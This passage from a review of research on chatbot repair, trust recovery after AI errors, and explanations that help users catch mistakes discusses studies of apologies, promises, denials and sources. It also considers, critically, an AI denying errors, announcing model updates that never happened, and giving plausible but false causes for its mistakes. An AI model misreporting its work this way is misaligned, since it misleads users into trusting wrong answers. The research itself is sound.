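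The taxonomy is broader than the practices Erdal identified for holding a chatbot to account, because it includes requests that don't demand an explanation, such as asking for a friendlier email. It has 25 categories for 21 transcripts, so some categories may rest on few examples. The transcripts can show the variety of repairs, but not how common each kind is or how often it succeeds.

Repair work can also affect what a user thinks of the chatbot. If she rewrites her request three times, she may credit the chatbot with the final answer even though she supplied the crucial facts. Or she may judge it incompetent because of the effort, even though she had only changed her mind about the style. A good final answer is weak evidence of what the chatbot would have produced without her help.

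### An explainer that waits for questions

Klowait, Erofeeva and colleagues (2024), in *Can AI explain AI?*, observed what people do when a chatbot is available to explain another AI system. In 29 sessions, 77 participants explored a simulation in which cartoon cats learned to dodge falling hot dogs. Sliders controlled the learning process, and some had obscure labels such as "Top K". Pythia, a chatbot based on GPT-4, appeared beside the simulation. It had information about the simulation and could receive its source code.

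Two participants, Wes and Dan, treated Pythia as a partner. After explaining the mutation rate, Pythia asked whether they understood the role of mutation in genetic algorithms, which improve a system by varying its most successful versions. They laughed, admitted that they weren't sure, and typed that they understood "to some extent" and would like it to elaborate. Pythia's question had given them the opportunity to start this repair.

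Another pair, Ali and Zoe, decided on their own that the reset button locked in the values they had chosen on the sliders. In fact it restored the default values and restarted the simulation. In other sessions, people moved the mouse or pressed arrow keys and wrongly concluded that they were training the cats. Pythia could have corrected these beliefs, but it replied only when someone wrote to it.

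Klowait and colleagues conclude that a chatbot designed to explain truly does so only when people actively treat it as a partner in building the explanation. This is partly true by definition, since a chatbot that waits for questions cannot explain anything to people who do not ask. The researchers analysed three excerpts in detail and did not measure how much participants understood, so the study cannot show whether those who engaged with Pythia learned more. It does show that people can form a mistaken explanation of an AI system while a chatbot that could correct it is on the same screen.

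A colleague watching Ali and Zoe could have seen the misunderstanding and asked what they thought the button did. With Pythia, they would first have had to suspect that they were wrong. People may also be less likely to raise a problem with a machine. *Cross-Disciplinary Taxonomy and Modeling of Misunderstanding Generation, Amplification, and Detection* (Abbaschian, 2026) cites research in which people in conversation initiated repair about once every 1.4 minutes. It also cites a 2016 study in which people did so less often when they knew they were addressing an artificial agent. Today's chatbots respond to requests for repair far more fluently than the agents of that time, so users may now be more willing to ask.

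## Whether apologies and explanations restore trust

Suppose the woman with the loan finds a £200 early-repayment fee on her next statement and tells the chatbot. Its new calculation shows that repaying early cost her £50 instead of saving her £150. Even after this correction, she may not trust the chatbot enough to ask it about her mortgage.

Trust repair is an attempt to restore trust after a failure like this. It deals with what the user thinks of the chatbot afterwards, and it can succeed even if repair in the conversation analysts' sense, which deals with the misunderstanding itself, fails, or the other way round.

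### Correcting the answer and keeping credibility

Sen and Lee (2026), in *Correct Yourself, Keep My Trust*, separated the two outcomes. They recruited 120 people to chat with Drew, a social chatbot that made small talk about topics such as favourite dishes. Drew then made a false health claim, such as that spinach is an exceptionally good source of iron. Later, one group saw the claim corrected by a web page, another by an expert chatbot called Dr. Kerry, and the third by Drew itself. The table gives average results on seven-point scales.

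| Source of the correction | Fall in belief in the false claim | Drew's trustworthiness | Drew's expertise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drew | 2.79 | 5.59 | 5.52 |
| Dr. Kerry | 3.00 | 4.79 | 4.72 |
| Web page | 2.61 | 4.76 | 4.78 |

Belief in the claim fell by similar amounts in all three groups (*p* = 0.64). But participants rated Drew about 0.6 standard deviations more trustworthy and more expert when it corrected itself. Some took the correction as a sign of honesty, or as evidence that Drew was learning.

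Sen and Lee conclude that only self-correction avoided damaging Drew's credibility. But they measured credibility only at the end, so they cannot show how much any group's trust fell. Many participants probably learned of the mistake only from the correction, so a group that received no correction might have trusted Drew most and still believed the claim about spinach.

The study is also too small to establish that the three corrections worked equally well. Its tests cover only 102 participants, and by a rough calculation, the results are consistent with Dr. Kerry having reduced belief by a point more than Drew did. The researchers made sure that Drew's correction was right, whereas real chatbots sometimes retract right answers.

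### The usual strategies

Researchers who study robots have mostly compared apologies, explanations, denials and promises. Studies of chatbots have added others, such as offering the user a choice of what to do next. After the woman's complaint, the chatbot could try any of these:

| Strategy | Possible reply |
|---|---|
| Apology that accepts blame | "I'm sorry. I should have asked about fees." |
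| Apology that deflects blame | "I'm sorry. Your lender doesn't make its fees clear." |
| Explanation | "I compared the interest rates but had no information about fees." |
| Denial | "My calculation was correct. The fee is a separate matter." |
| Promise | "I'll ask about fees next time." |
| Offering options | "Shall I redo the calculation, or help you query the fee?" |

Real messages often combine several strategies. In *Modeling Trust Dynamics in Robot-Assisted Delivery* (2025), one "long explanation" for a wrong delivery gives a cause (a smudge on the robot's cameras), reports a fix (a staff member has cleaned the lens) and promises that the mistake won't happen again. If trust recovers, any of the three could be the reason.

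The word "apology" can cover different messages. *AI Apology* (Harland, Dazeley and colleagues, 2024) reviews research on apologies by AI systems and lists twelve components of an effective apology. These include accepting responsibility, explaining what happened, expressing regret, resolving to improve and offering to make up for the harm. The list counts explanations and promises as parts of an apology, though many experiments treat them as alternatives to one.

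### Chatbots that admit a mistake

Konopka and Wiesche (2025), in *Can “AI” Repair Trust?*, tested four strategies for repairing trust with 357 people who used a customer service chatbot for a simulated online shop. The chatbot either misunderstood a request or failed to understand it at all, then apologised, asked a question, explained its response, offered options or did nothing to repair trust.

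Apologies, explanations and options all produced significantly more trust than no repair, but questions did not. The two human-like strategies (apologies and questions) did not differ significantly overall from the two based on explainable AI (explanations and options). Strategies the chatbot carried out itself worked better than those that needed the user's help.

TU Dortmund's *Publication of a Study on AI Explainability and Trust Repair* illustrates these strategies and reports another experiment by the same two researchers. In the illustration, the chatbot's question is "Could you please point out where I made an error?" This leaves the user to find the error, which may be why the question did little to restore trust. The explanation is a form of feature attribution that shows a score for each word, such as 0.78 for "jeans" and 0.65 for "missing".

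In an experiment with 261 participants, human-like strategies and those based on explainable AI restored reported trust in a chatbot about equally well. But participants who received explanations based on explainable AI were significantly more likely to keep using the chatbot, a difference that a questionnaire alone would not have shown. Continued use helps users only if the chatbot's later answers are good enough.

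In *Evaluation of Failure Communication Strategies for Trust Repair in Human-AI Collaboration*, Klein, Wurm and colleagues (2026) asked participants to build LEGO cars with guidance from a language-model assistant. Participants trusted the assistant significantly more when it told them about its mistakes than when it didn't try to repair trust. Early messages tended to work better than late ones.

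Klein and colleagues conclude that communicating failures is important for appropriately calibrated trust, but higher trust does not establish this. When the assistant admits a mistake, a builder may reasonably become more confident that it will admit others, but the admission is no reason to expect fewer mistakes. Testing calibration would require comparing builders' trust with how often the assistant's later instructions were right.

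### Regaining trust after a run of mistakes

In *Trust Development and Repair in AI-Assisted Decision-Making during Complementary Expertise*, Pareek, Velloso and Goncalves (2024) studied how people lose and regain trust in an AI system when they can judge some of its answers but not others. Half of their 300 participants checked a simulated AI's identifications of shapes, and half checked its identifications of animals. Some items were familiar, such as circles and dogs. Others were rare animals or invented shapes with names like "Pyrangle", so participants could not tell whether the AI was right.

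The AI was right 80 per cent of the time in the first phase, 20 per cent in the second and 80 per cent again in the third. Before the third phase, participants saw an apology, a denial, a promise, an announcement that the AI's model had been updated, or no message. Each condition had 30 people for shapes and 30 for animals.

During the second phase, average trust on a seven-point scale fell from 3.94 to 3.20 for shapes and from 4.42 to 3.72 for animals. The next table compares trust after the third phase with trust in the group that saw no message. Its figures come from the published comparisons between strategies, which account for participants' earlier trust.

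| Message | Difference in trust, shapes | Difference in trust, animals |
|---|---|---|
| Model update | +0.71 | +0.72 |
| Apology | +0.32 | +0.26 |
| Promise | +0.04 | −0.03 |
| Denial | −0.24 | −0.34 |

The model update restored trust significantly better than a promise, a denial or no message. It raised trust above its level in the first phase, even though the AI was no more accurate than before. The apology was significantly better than a denial, but the evidence that it was better than no message is weak. Trust was higher after the apology than after no message in both tasks, but a rough calculation suggests that neither difference was significant.

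Participants' comments suggest that denial did badly because people had seen the AI get familiar items wrong, so its claim to be accurate made it seem deceptive. Some participants also dismissed the emotional messages. One wrote, "AI doesn't have feelings to apologise so it didn't influence my trust." Pareek and colleagues suggest that the update worked partly because it implied both a cause for the earlier mistakes, such as a faulty algorithm, and a reason to expect fewer in future.

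The AI was simulated, and no update had taken place. The message announcing one was still a good guide to the AI's later performance, because accuracy rose from 20 to 80 per cent. The experiment had no condition in which the AI announced an update and then stayed at 20 per cent, so it cannot show how long a misleading message would have kept trust up.

The researchers also recorded whether participants agreed with each identification. When the AI had just identified a familiar item correctly, the odds that participants would accept its identification of the next unfamiliar item were about 1.6 times as high. Participants still judged unfamiliar items correctly only about half the time. Pareek and colleagues compared the repair strategies only on the trust scale, so their results do not show whether any message helped people accept right answers or reject wrong ones.

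### Repeated failures

Apologies may become less convincing as mistakes are repeated. Esterwood and Robert (2023), in *Three Strikes and you are out!*, had 240 people work with a robot that made repeated mistakes and responded with apologies, denials, explanations or promises. After three mistakes, none of these strategies had fully restored the robot's perceived trustworthiness. Robert saw this as support for the adage "three strikes and you're out", according to the University of Michigan School of Information's *Robot* (2023).

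*When Robots Say No* (2025) suggests that the mistakes may have come too quickly for trust to recover between them. A less worrying interpretation is that participants may have been right to trust the robot less, because a robot that has failed three times is probably less reliable than they first thought.

Promises carry an additional risk. *Oops, I Did It Again (But I Know It)* (Tabatabaei, Kostakos and Johal, 2026) cites a study by Karli and colleagues in which a robot's promise to improve raised trust more than an explanation of its failure did. But in a study by Nesset and colleagues, which the paper also cites, trust fell further after a second failure if the robot had promised to improve than if it had said nothing about the first.

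These findings are compatible. Suppose a promise adds *g* to trust if the robot succeeds next time and costs an extra *c* if it fails. If the chance of failure is *q*, the promise raises trust on average only when

*q* < *g* / (*g* + *c*).

If breaking a promise lowers trust three times as much as keeping one raises it, a robot must break fewer than a quarter of its promises for trust to rise overall. A promise is therefore a poor way to restore trust if nobody has fixed the system.

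Trust also depends on whether failures repeat or vary. Tabatabaei and colleagues asked 54 people to solve six puzzles with a robot arm that failed during three of them. The arm froze for 15 seconds, put a piece in the wrong place or failed to pick one up. Trust and perceived intelligence fell less when the same failure happened three times than when each failure was different. A repeated fault may be easier to anticipate and to attribute to a single cause.

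Participants also rated the robot higher when it acknowledged its failures, even if it didn't identify the fault and said only that something might have gone wrong and asked them to make any necessary fixes. In the conditions where the robot named the fault, it also corrected misplaced and dropped pieces, so the effect of the explanation is hard to isolate.

Some of these results may not apply to chatbots. People working with a robot can usually see it drop a piece, whereas chatbot users often miss a false statement. A robot's physical presence and facial expressions can also affect trust. A robot in an experiment typically repeats one task, while a chatbot user may ask about a loan and then a recipe, so the earlier mistake is weak evidence about the next answer. The bank customers studied by Følstad and colleagues, for example, trusted the chatbot with a new task soon after it had failed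 at another.

A broken promise may also be harder to detect. If the chatbot promises the woman to ask about fees, she can check whether it does so next time, but she cannot easily check a vague promise to be "more careful". A new conversation may also start without any record of the promise.

### Why findings on explanation conflict

Konopka and Wiesche found that explanations and apologies both restored trust, but Karli and colleagues found that an explanation did less to restore trust than a promise did. Tabatabaei and colleagues cite research in which a specific explanation worked better than a general acknowledgement, but in their own experiment a vague admission also helped. Harland and colleagues report that early research on apologies had mixed results and that different approaches are hard to compare across studies.

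One reason for the conflict is that errors differ in kind. In *Would You Trust Me Now?*, Mélot-Chesnel and De Graaf found that failures of competence mainly affected people's trust in a robot's performance, while failures of integrity did more damage to moral trust. Explaining that a robot misread a room number may therefore do more to reassure people who doubted its honesty than people who doubted its competence.

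Users may also disagree about which kind of failure they have seen. Some of Drew's users treated the false health claim as an honest mistake. But one participant in the group that heard the correction from Dr. Kerry suspected that Drew had been friendly in order to hide a lie. The same explanation could work for users who see a mistake and fail for those who suspect a lie.

Findings also differ on whether a system should accept blame. In *Owning Mistakes Sincerely*, an online study with 37 participants, people considered AI agents more intelligent and likeable when the agents accepted blame and apologised sincerely than when they blamed others. But *When Robots Say No* describes a study of robot navigation in which the most effective explanation attributed the failure to external factors. Pareek and colleagues cite an experiment by Kim and Song that may help reconcile these results. Accepting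 blame worked better for agents designed to seem human, while blaming external factors worked better for other agents.

Another difference is whether the system went on to complete the task. In *REX*, Lee, Praveena and Mutlu (2024) asked 162 people to read about a household robot that could not do as its user asked. In one story, the user wants the groceries on the kitchen counter, but someone else is painting it. Participants reported more trust and satisfaction when the robot put the groceries on the table and explained why than when it did neither. Every version with an alternative action also had an explanation, so the study cannot show how much the explanation contributed.

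Strategies that offer options have the same problem, because choosing one may let the user finish the task. *Less is More or More is Better?* (Benner, Janson and Tan, 2025) distinguishes explaining a chatbot's breakdown from acting to repair it, and reports a significant benefit from action. Someone who wants a refund may care more about getting it than about why the chatbot misunderstood the first request.

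Results also depend on what researchers measure. Harland and colleagues cite a study in which an apology restored a robot's likeability but did less for its perceived intelligence. Most of the experiments above compared strategies using ratings of trust or similar qualities. The second experiment by Konopka and Wiesche also measured continued use, and Sen and Lee measured changes in belief. None of the reported results show whether a strategy changed how often people later followed correct and incorrect advice.

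### Restoring trust without improving the system

A strategy that restores trust without making the system more reliable can leave the user worse off. An apology that persuades her to follow more of a chatbot's answers, right and wrong alike, helps her if most of them are right. If most are wrong, the apology harms her by undoing the distrust that protected her.

The user cannot tell from the apology alone which situation she is in. By the standard of Jacovi and colleagues, any trust the apology restores is unwarranted unless the system's actual ability causes that trust.

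Developers benefit from continued use in either case, and an apology costs much less than fixing a model. *Chatbot Apologies* (Buccella, D'Cruz and Magnus, 2024) adds the objection that a chatbot is not the kind of agent that can express remorse, take responsibility or repair a trusting relationship, so its words only have the form of an apology. A user who forgives the chatbot because it seems sorry is then relying on a quality it does not have.

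An apology without remorse can still be useful if it contains accurate information. Harland and colleagues say that one function of an apology is to inform the other person, along with giving emotional support and upholding standards of behaviour. Someone who learns what went wrong can adjust her trust and know what to expect next time.

Suppose the woman asks the chatbot 100 questions about money, 20 of which involve fees. It answers 6 of the fee questions correctly and 76 of the other 80. If she follows every answer, she will follow 18 wrong ones. If the chatbot accurately explains that it lacks information about fees, she can check those 20 answers herself and follow the rest. She will then follow 76 right answers and only 4 wrong ones.

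This explanation lowers her trust in the chatbot on one subject but gives her no reason to stop using it for others. An apology alone would not help her tell the subjects apart, so she might keep following all 100 answers, or stop using the chatbot and lose 82 correct ones.

The benefit disappears if the explanation is false. Suppose the chatbot blames its mistake on tax rules, which 20 of the other questions involve. If its 4 mistakes outside fees are evenly spread, checking the tax answers will catch only one of them. She will follow the other 17 wrong answers, perhaps more confidently than before, because she believes she has dealt with the problem.

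Some evidence suggests that people work better with a system when they can predict its mistakes. Tabatabaei and colleagues cite a study in which logistics professionals came to trust an imperfect planning system more as they learned to anticipate its suggestions and make small adjustments. But they learned this through experience, not from the system's explanations of its faults. None of the experiments above compared a true explanation of a fault with an equally fluent false one.

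A chatbot's own account is a doubtful source for such information, since a chatbot engaged in what Erdal calls performative accountability can give a plausible cause for almost any mistake. A developer could provide better information by testing the chatbot on fee questions and publishing the error rate. Announcing a model update would also be more useful if the announcement included error rates from before and after the change. The woman would then have a reason to trust the new version more, or to keep checking the fees herself.

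## Explanations designed to help users catch errors

The chatbot can help the woman check the fees herself by adding that its advice holds only if the lender charges no early-repayment fee, and that her loan agreement lists any fees.

An explanation helps users rely on an AI appropriately only if it looks different when the answer is wrong or makes the answer easier to check. Otherwise, it can change how much advice users follow without helping them tell good advice from bad.

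### Verifying an answer

Fok and Weld, in *In Search of Verifiability*, argue that explanations improve decisions only to the extent that they let people verify the AI's answer. Suppose an AI reports that there is a way through a maze. Without an explanation, a user has to solve the maze herself or take the answer on trust. If the AI draws the path, she only has to follow it and see whether it crosses a wall. Many mathematical problems also have solutions that are slow to find but quick to check.

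Most AI explanations don't provide this kind of proof. An AI might classify a film review as positive and highlight the reviewer's praise for the special effects. The highlighting may accurately show what influenced the AI, but the reviewer could go on to call the film terrible, so the user still has to read the whole review. The AI can also reach the right answer for a bad reason, and a user who spots the bad reason may reject the answer.

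Fok and Weld list 29 tasks from earlier studies and note whether teams of people and an AI did better than either the people or the AI alone. The teams did better in all five tasks where the explanation allowed verification. They also did better in three of the other 24, but in those three they did so even when people saw only the AI's answers and confidence. The pattern is striking, though Fok and Weld classified the explanations themselves and could have known the results when they did.

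They consider verifiability more important than faithfulness for a single decision. A path through the maze is equally good proof that the exit can be reached, even if the AI found the exit some other way and drew the path afterwards.

But a check has to cover everything the answer depends on. If the question is which of three exits is nearest, a path to one doesn't show how far away the other two are. Fok and Weld expect that showing the shortest path to each exit would help people, although they did not test this. Similarly, the woman could verify every figure in the chatbot's interest calculation and still not learn about the fee.

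### The cost of checking

Even when users can check an answer, they may decide that it isn't worth the effort. Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, argue that overreliance often results from weighing costs against benefits in this way. In a simple version of the idea, *p* is the chance that the answer is right, *d* the chance that a check reveals an error if there is one, *L* the loss from following a wrong answer and *c* the cost of checking. A check is worthwhile when

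(1 − *p*)*dL* > *c*.

An explanation can help by raising *d* or lowering *c*. Vasconcelos and colleagues tested their account in five experiments with 731 people, who had to pick a maze's true exit from four options. A simulated AI suggested an exit and was right 80 per cent of the time. Highlighting the AI's path made no detectable difference to overreliance in small and medium mazes, but reduced it in large ones, which took much more effort to solve alone. Written directions such as "left, up, right" worked no better than no explanation, presumably because they were tedious to follow. People also accepted fewer wrong answers from the AI when a correct answer earned them 50 cents instead of 1 cent.

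In the most obvious version, the path turned blue after crossing a wall. The 15 people who saw this version never accepted a wrong answer.

These experiments show that people will check an answer if checking is easy enough, but not that real explanations make it easy. Whenever the simulated AI was wrong, its path went through a wall, so the evidence of the error was always on the screen. With a chatbot's mistakes, the evidence often isn't there. And if a system could mark the exact point where it went wrong, its developers could usually have it correct the answer instead.

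### Sources and contradictions

Links to sources should make answers quicker to check because users don't have to search for the evidence. *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (Kim, Vaughan and colleagues, 2025) tested this with 308 Americans. Each answered eight factual questions that most people get wrong, with help from a fictional chatbot called Theta, which was wrong half the time. Theta gave an answer alone or with an explanation, three links, or both.

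| Theta's response | Followed right answers (%) | Followed wrong answers (%) | Time spent when Theta was wrong (minutes) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 67 | 78 | 0.89 |
| Answer and explanation | 78 | 83 | 1.05 |
| Answer and sources | 73 | 68 | 1.39 |
| Answer, explanation and sources | 80 | 77 | 1.44 |

Explanations made people follow more of Theta's answers, both right and wrong. Sources without an explanation made people follow more right answers and fewer wrong ones, though they took about half a minute longer when Theta was wrong. When Theta gave both an explanation and sources, people followed wrong answers almost as often as when it gave neither.

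The best choice depends on how accurate the chatbot is. In the experiment, participants were right most often with sources alone (52.6 per cent, compared with 51.5 per cent for both). If they behaved the same way with a chatbot that was right 80 per cent of the time, they would be right more often with both (69 per cent) than with sources alone (65 per cent), because following right answers would matter more. The links in the experiment also led to real, relevant and mostly accurate pages, which is not true of every link a chatbot provides.

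An explanation can look different when the answer is wrong, for example by contradicting itself. Three of Theta's 12 explanations for wrong answers did this. In one, the claim that more than two-thirds of South Americans live in Brazil was followed by populations of 213 million for Brazil and about 430 million for the continent. Participants followed wrong answers 70 per cent of the time when the explanation contradicted itself and 83 per cent of the time when it was consistent.

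However, people followed about 73 per cent of wrong answers that had no explanation, so a contradictory explanation was little better than none. The contradictions arose by chance, in only three questions, which people may have found easier. Kim and colleagues suggest that designers highlight contradictions for users, but did not test this.

### Linking claims to evidence

A user who gets a link still has to find the relevant passage. The system described in *PaperTrail* does some of this work for researchers who ask a chatbot about scientific papers. It splits the chatbot's answer into claims and matches them with claims and evidence in the papers. It then marks claims that the papers don't support and lists relevant claims from the papers that the answer left out. The list of omissions could reveal mistakes like the missing fee, which users wouldn't find by checking only what the chatbot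 wrote.

Twenty-six researchers at NASA edited two texts about Mars exploration that a language model had written, using PaperTrail for one and ordinary source citations for the other. They trusted the model significantly less after using PaperTrail but did not rewrite detectably more of its text. They liked the idea of seeing the evidence in detail but found the screen cluttered, and they had only about 20 minutes for each text.

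This suggests that making people doubt an answer is not enough if they lack the time to act on their doubts. But the amount of rewriting is only a rough measure of reliance, because people also leave a sentence alone when they have checked it and found it correct. The system can also miss claims, so an answer with no warnings could still contain an unsupported one. In tests on two sets of scientific texts, it found 62 and 88 per cent of the claims that earlier researchers had identified.

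### Warnings and highlighted words

Some designs try to make users more careful without giving them new evidence. Bo, Wan and Anderson (2024), in *To Rely or Not to Rely?*, compared three such designs. Their 400 participants answered logic questions from the US law school admission test and estimated how many chickpeas or jellybeans were in a jar. They first answered alone, then saw advice from GPT-4o and could change their answers.

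One group saw ordinary advice with an explanation. The second group also saw a reminder to verify it. The third saw red highlighting on the words to which the model had assigned a low probability. The fourth saw the reasoning but had to work out the final answer themselves. The table covers the logic questions on which participants initially disagreed with the advice.

| Advice | Followed right advice (%) | Rejected wrong advice (%) |
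|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 66 | 44 |
| With a reminder to verify | 71 | 56 |
| With uncertain words highlighted | 52 | 62 |
| Without the final answer | 58 | 63 |

Highlighting uncertain words and leaving out the answer both led people to reject significantly more wrong advice. They also seem to have led people to reject more correct advice, although those differences were not statistically significant. If 80 per cent of the advice in these disagreements had been correct, highlighting would have lowered the share of good decisions from 62 to 54 per cent.

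Highlighting low-probability words may mislead users because a word's probability is a poor guide to whether a statement is true. A model may give "roughly" a low probability only because "about" would have fit equally well.

The reminder was the only design that significantly improved the ratio of right to wrong advice that people followed (*p* = 0.04), and it took them little extra time. The improvement is surprising because the reminder was the same whether the advice was right or wrong. It may have prompted people to reread the question, which is often enough to check a logical argument. It did not clearly help them estimate the contents of a jar, where they could not see everything they had to count.

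But the benefit may also be due to chance, since it was the only significant result among 12 comparisons of this ratio. Each participant saw the reminder only four times, and Bo and colleagues warn that people may learn to ignore a message that never changes.

Leaving out the answer had clearer drawbacks. In the jar task, it nearly doubled the time people spent on the advice relative to their first attempt. They also used helpful advice less often, with the rate falling from 91 to 67 per cent by the most sensitive measure.

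### Explaining limits beforehand

Developers can also tell people about a system's weaknesses before they use it. *Exploring Trust Calibration in XAI* (Ventura, Katzke and colleagues, 2026) reports a preregistered experiment on this with 418 people in the UK. Participants saw one of five introductions to an AI that examines photographs of skin for signs of melanoma, then rated 15 of its predictions. The fullest introduction showed that blurring, rotating or brightening a photograph could greatly change the AI's prediction, even though the skin was the same.

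The researchers compared participants' ratings with six measures of the AI's actual performance. On three of the measures, people who saw the fullest introduction differed significantly from those who saw the shortest in how well their trust in individual predictions matched the AI's performance. On four, the two groups differed significantly in how well their estimates of accuracy matched it. The introduction explained only about 3 per cent of the variation, and it had no detectable effect on overall trust in the AI once the researchers accounted for participants' backgrounds.

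One reason may be that the warning was general, and participants could not test it on individual cases by altering a photograph. They also did not get better at judging the AI over the 15 cases, but nobody told them which predictions were right. The study measured only ratings, so it does not show whether a warning would affect people's decisions about their health.

A system can withhold individual predictions that are doubtful. In *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (2025), clinicians made the right treatment decision 62 per cent of the time without AI, 50 per cent when they saw inaccurate AI predictions and 55 per cent when the system withheld those predictions. Withholding them recovered only part of the lost accuracy and increased false negatives.

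### Committing to an answer first

Another approach makes people think before they see the AI's answer. *To Trust or to Think* (2021) tested "cognitive forcing functions", which include asking people to give their own answer first and making them wait for the AI's. People who answer first will notice if the AI disagrees, and can compare its explanation with their own reasoning.

These designs reduced overreliance significantly more than simple explanations did. But Vasconcelos and colleagues point out that the designs also made people follow correct advice less often, and that people performed best with the designs they liked and trusted least. The benefits were greater for people who enjoy thinking hard. A company that chooses designs by customer preference could easily reject the most effective ones.

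Committing to an answer first is not enough. In the experiment by Bo and colleagues, everyone did this, but the group given ordinary advice rejected only 44 per cent of the wrong advice on logic questions. Committing first also helps little when users have no idea of the answer. Such users may do better with evidence for and against several options. In *AI at the Front Lines of Platform Governance* (2026), this kind of evidence raised accuracy by 28 percentage points over conventional explanations when the AI was wrong.

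### Learning from feedback

People could learn which explanations to believe if they found out afterwards which answers were right, but most experiments don't tell them. Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026), in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, re-analysed 74 studies from an earlier meta-analysis and found that only ten gave participants this feedback.

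They compared how well people did with an AI to how well the people or the AI did alone, whichever was better. The table gives the difference in standard deviations, with 95 per cent credible intervals. A negative figure means the combination did worse.

| Results included | With feedback | Without feedback |
|---|---|---|
| All | 0.12 (−0.28 to 0.34) | −0.17 (−0.37 to 0.00) |
| Only those with AI explanations | 0.30 (−0.18 to 0.48) | −0.31 (−0.48 to −0.11) |

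When people received explanations without feedback, the human-AI combination clearly did worse than the better of the human or the AI alone. When they received both, the combination tended to do better, but the interval includes zero. Without explanations, feedback made no clear difference. Berger and colleagues suggest that explanations help mainly when feedback lets people learn how reliable the AI is.

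This is a comparison between studies, and none of the 74 varied feedback experimentally. Those that gave feedback may have differed in other ways, such as having easier tasks. The direction of the results stayed the same when the researchers accounted for other study features one at a time. But the results for explanations with feedback come from only four studies. One of these, by Gagan Bansal and colleagues, is also on Fok and Weld's list. In that study, people and AI together did better than either alone even without explanations, so the explanations may not have caused the better performance.

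Feedback also improved reliance in the experiment by Jones and colleagues, but each assistant in that experiment was always right or always wrong, so participants did not have to learn which of its answers to believe. Chatbot users often get no feedback. For example, someone who takes a chatbot's advice on which job to accept may never know how the other job would have turned out.

### Checks that people skip and errors they miss

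Many people don't use the help they get. In the experiment by Kim and colleagues, 189 of the 308 participants never opened a link. When Theta was wrong, people who opened one still gave the right answer only 37 per cent of the time, compared with 24 per cent for those who didn't. Participants chose whether to open links, so some of this difference may reflect other differences between the two groups. Across all questions with links, those who opened one took about twice as long to answer.

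In *The Decision to Verify*, Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne (2026) let 199 people check a chatbot's answers against any other source and recorded the web pages they visited. Participants still accepted wrong answers. Whether they checked depended mainly on attitudes they already had, such as their trust in chatbots, and much less on the answer itself. Some always checked and others never did, so a better explanation may do little for people who never check.

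Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral Indicators of Overreliance During Interaction with Conversational Language Models*, planted false information in a chatbot's replies to 77 people. In one pattern of behaviour linked to overreliance, people hesitated and asked the same chatbot follow-up questions, which is not an independent check, and then accepted the false information anyway.

Experts miss errors too, especially small ones. In *EduPanel* (2026), experts reviewed an AI's ratings of teaching videos, and the researchers had deliberately made some of those ratings wrong. The experts detected 55 per cent of four-point errors but only 29 per cent of two-point errors. They also rarely acted on what they noticed, changing their own ratings in 21 per cent of cases where the AI was wrong and 17 per cent where it was right.

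As models become more accurate, users will see fewer errors, and those left may be harder to notice. Suppose a check takes one minute. If 20 per cent of answers are wrong and a check reveals 55 per cent of errors, a user will find one about every nine minutes. If only 1 per cent are wrong and a check reveals 29 per cent, finding one will take almost six hours, and few people would keep checking for that long.

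Sometimes they would be right to stop. Fok and Weld imagine a person who is right 60 per cent of the time and an AI that is right 99.999 per cent of the time. They argue that the person, when uncertain, should follow the AI even though it will occasionally be wrong. But a low error rate matters less when a mistake is very expensive. If a chatbot's advice has a 1 per cent chance of being wrong and a check would certainly reveal the error, the check is worth 50p when the mistake would cost £50, as the woman's did. For advice on a mortgage that could cost her £20,000, the check is worth £200.
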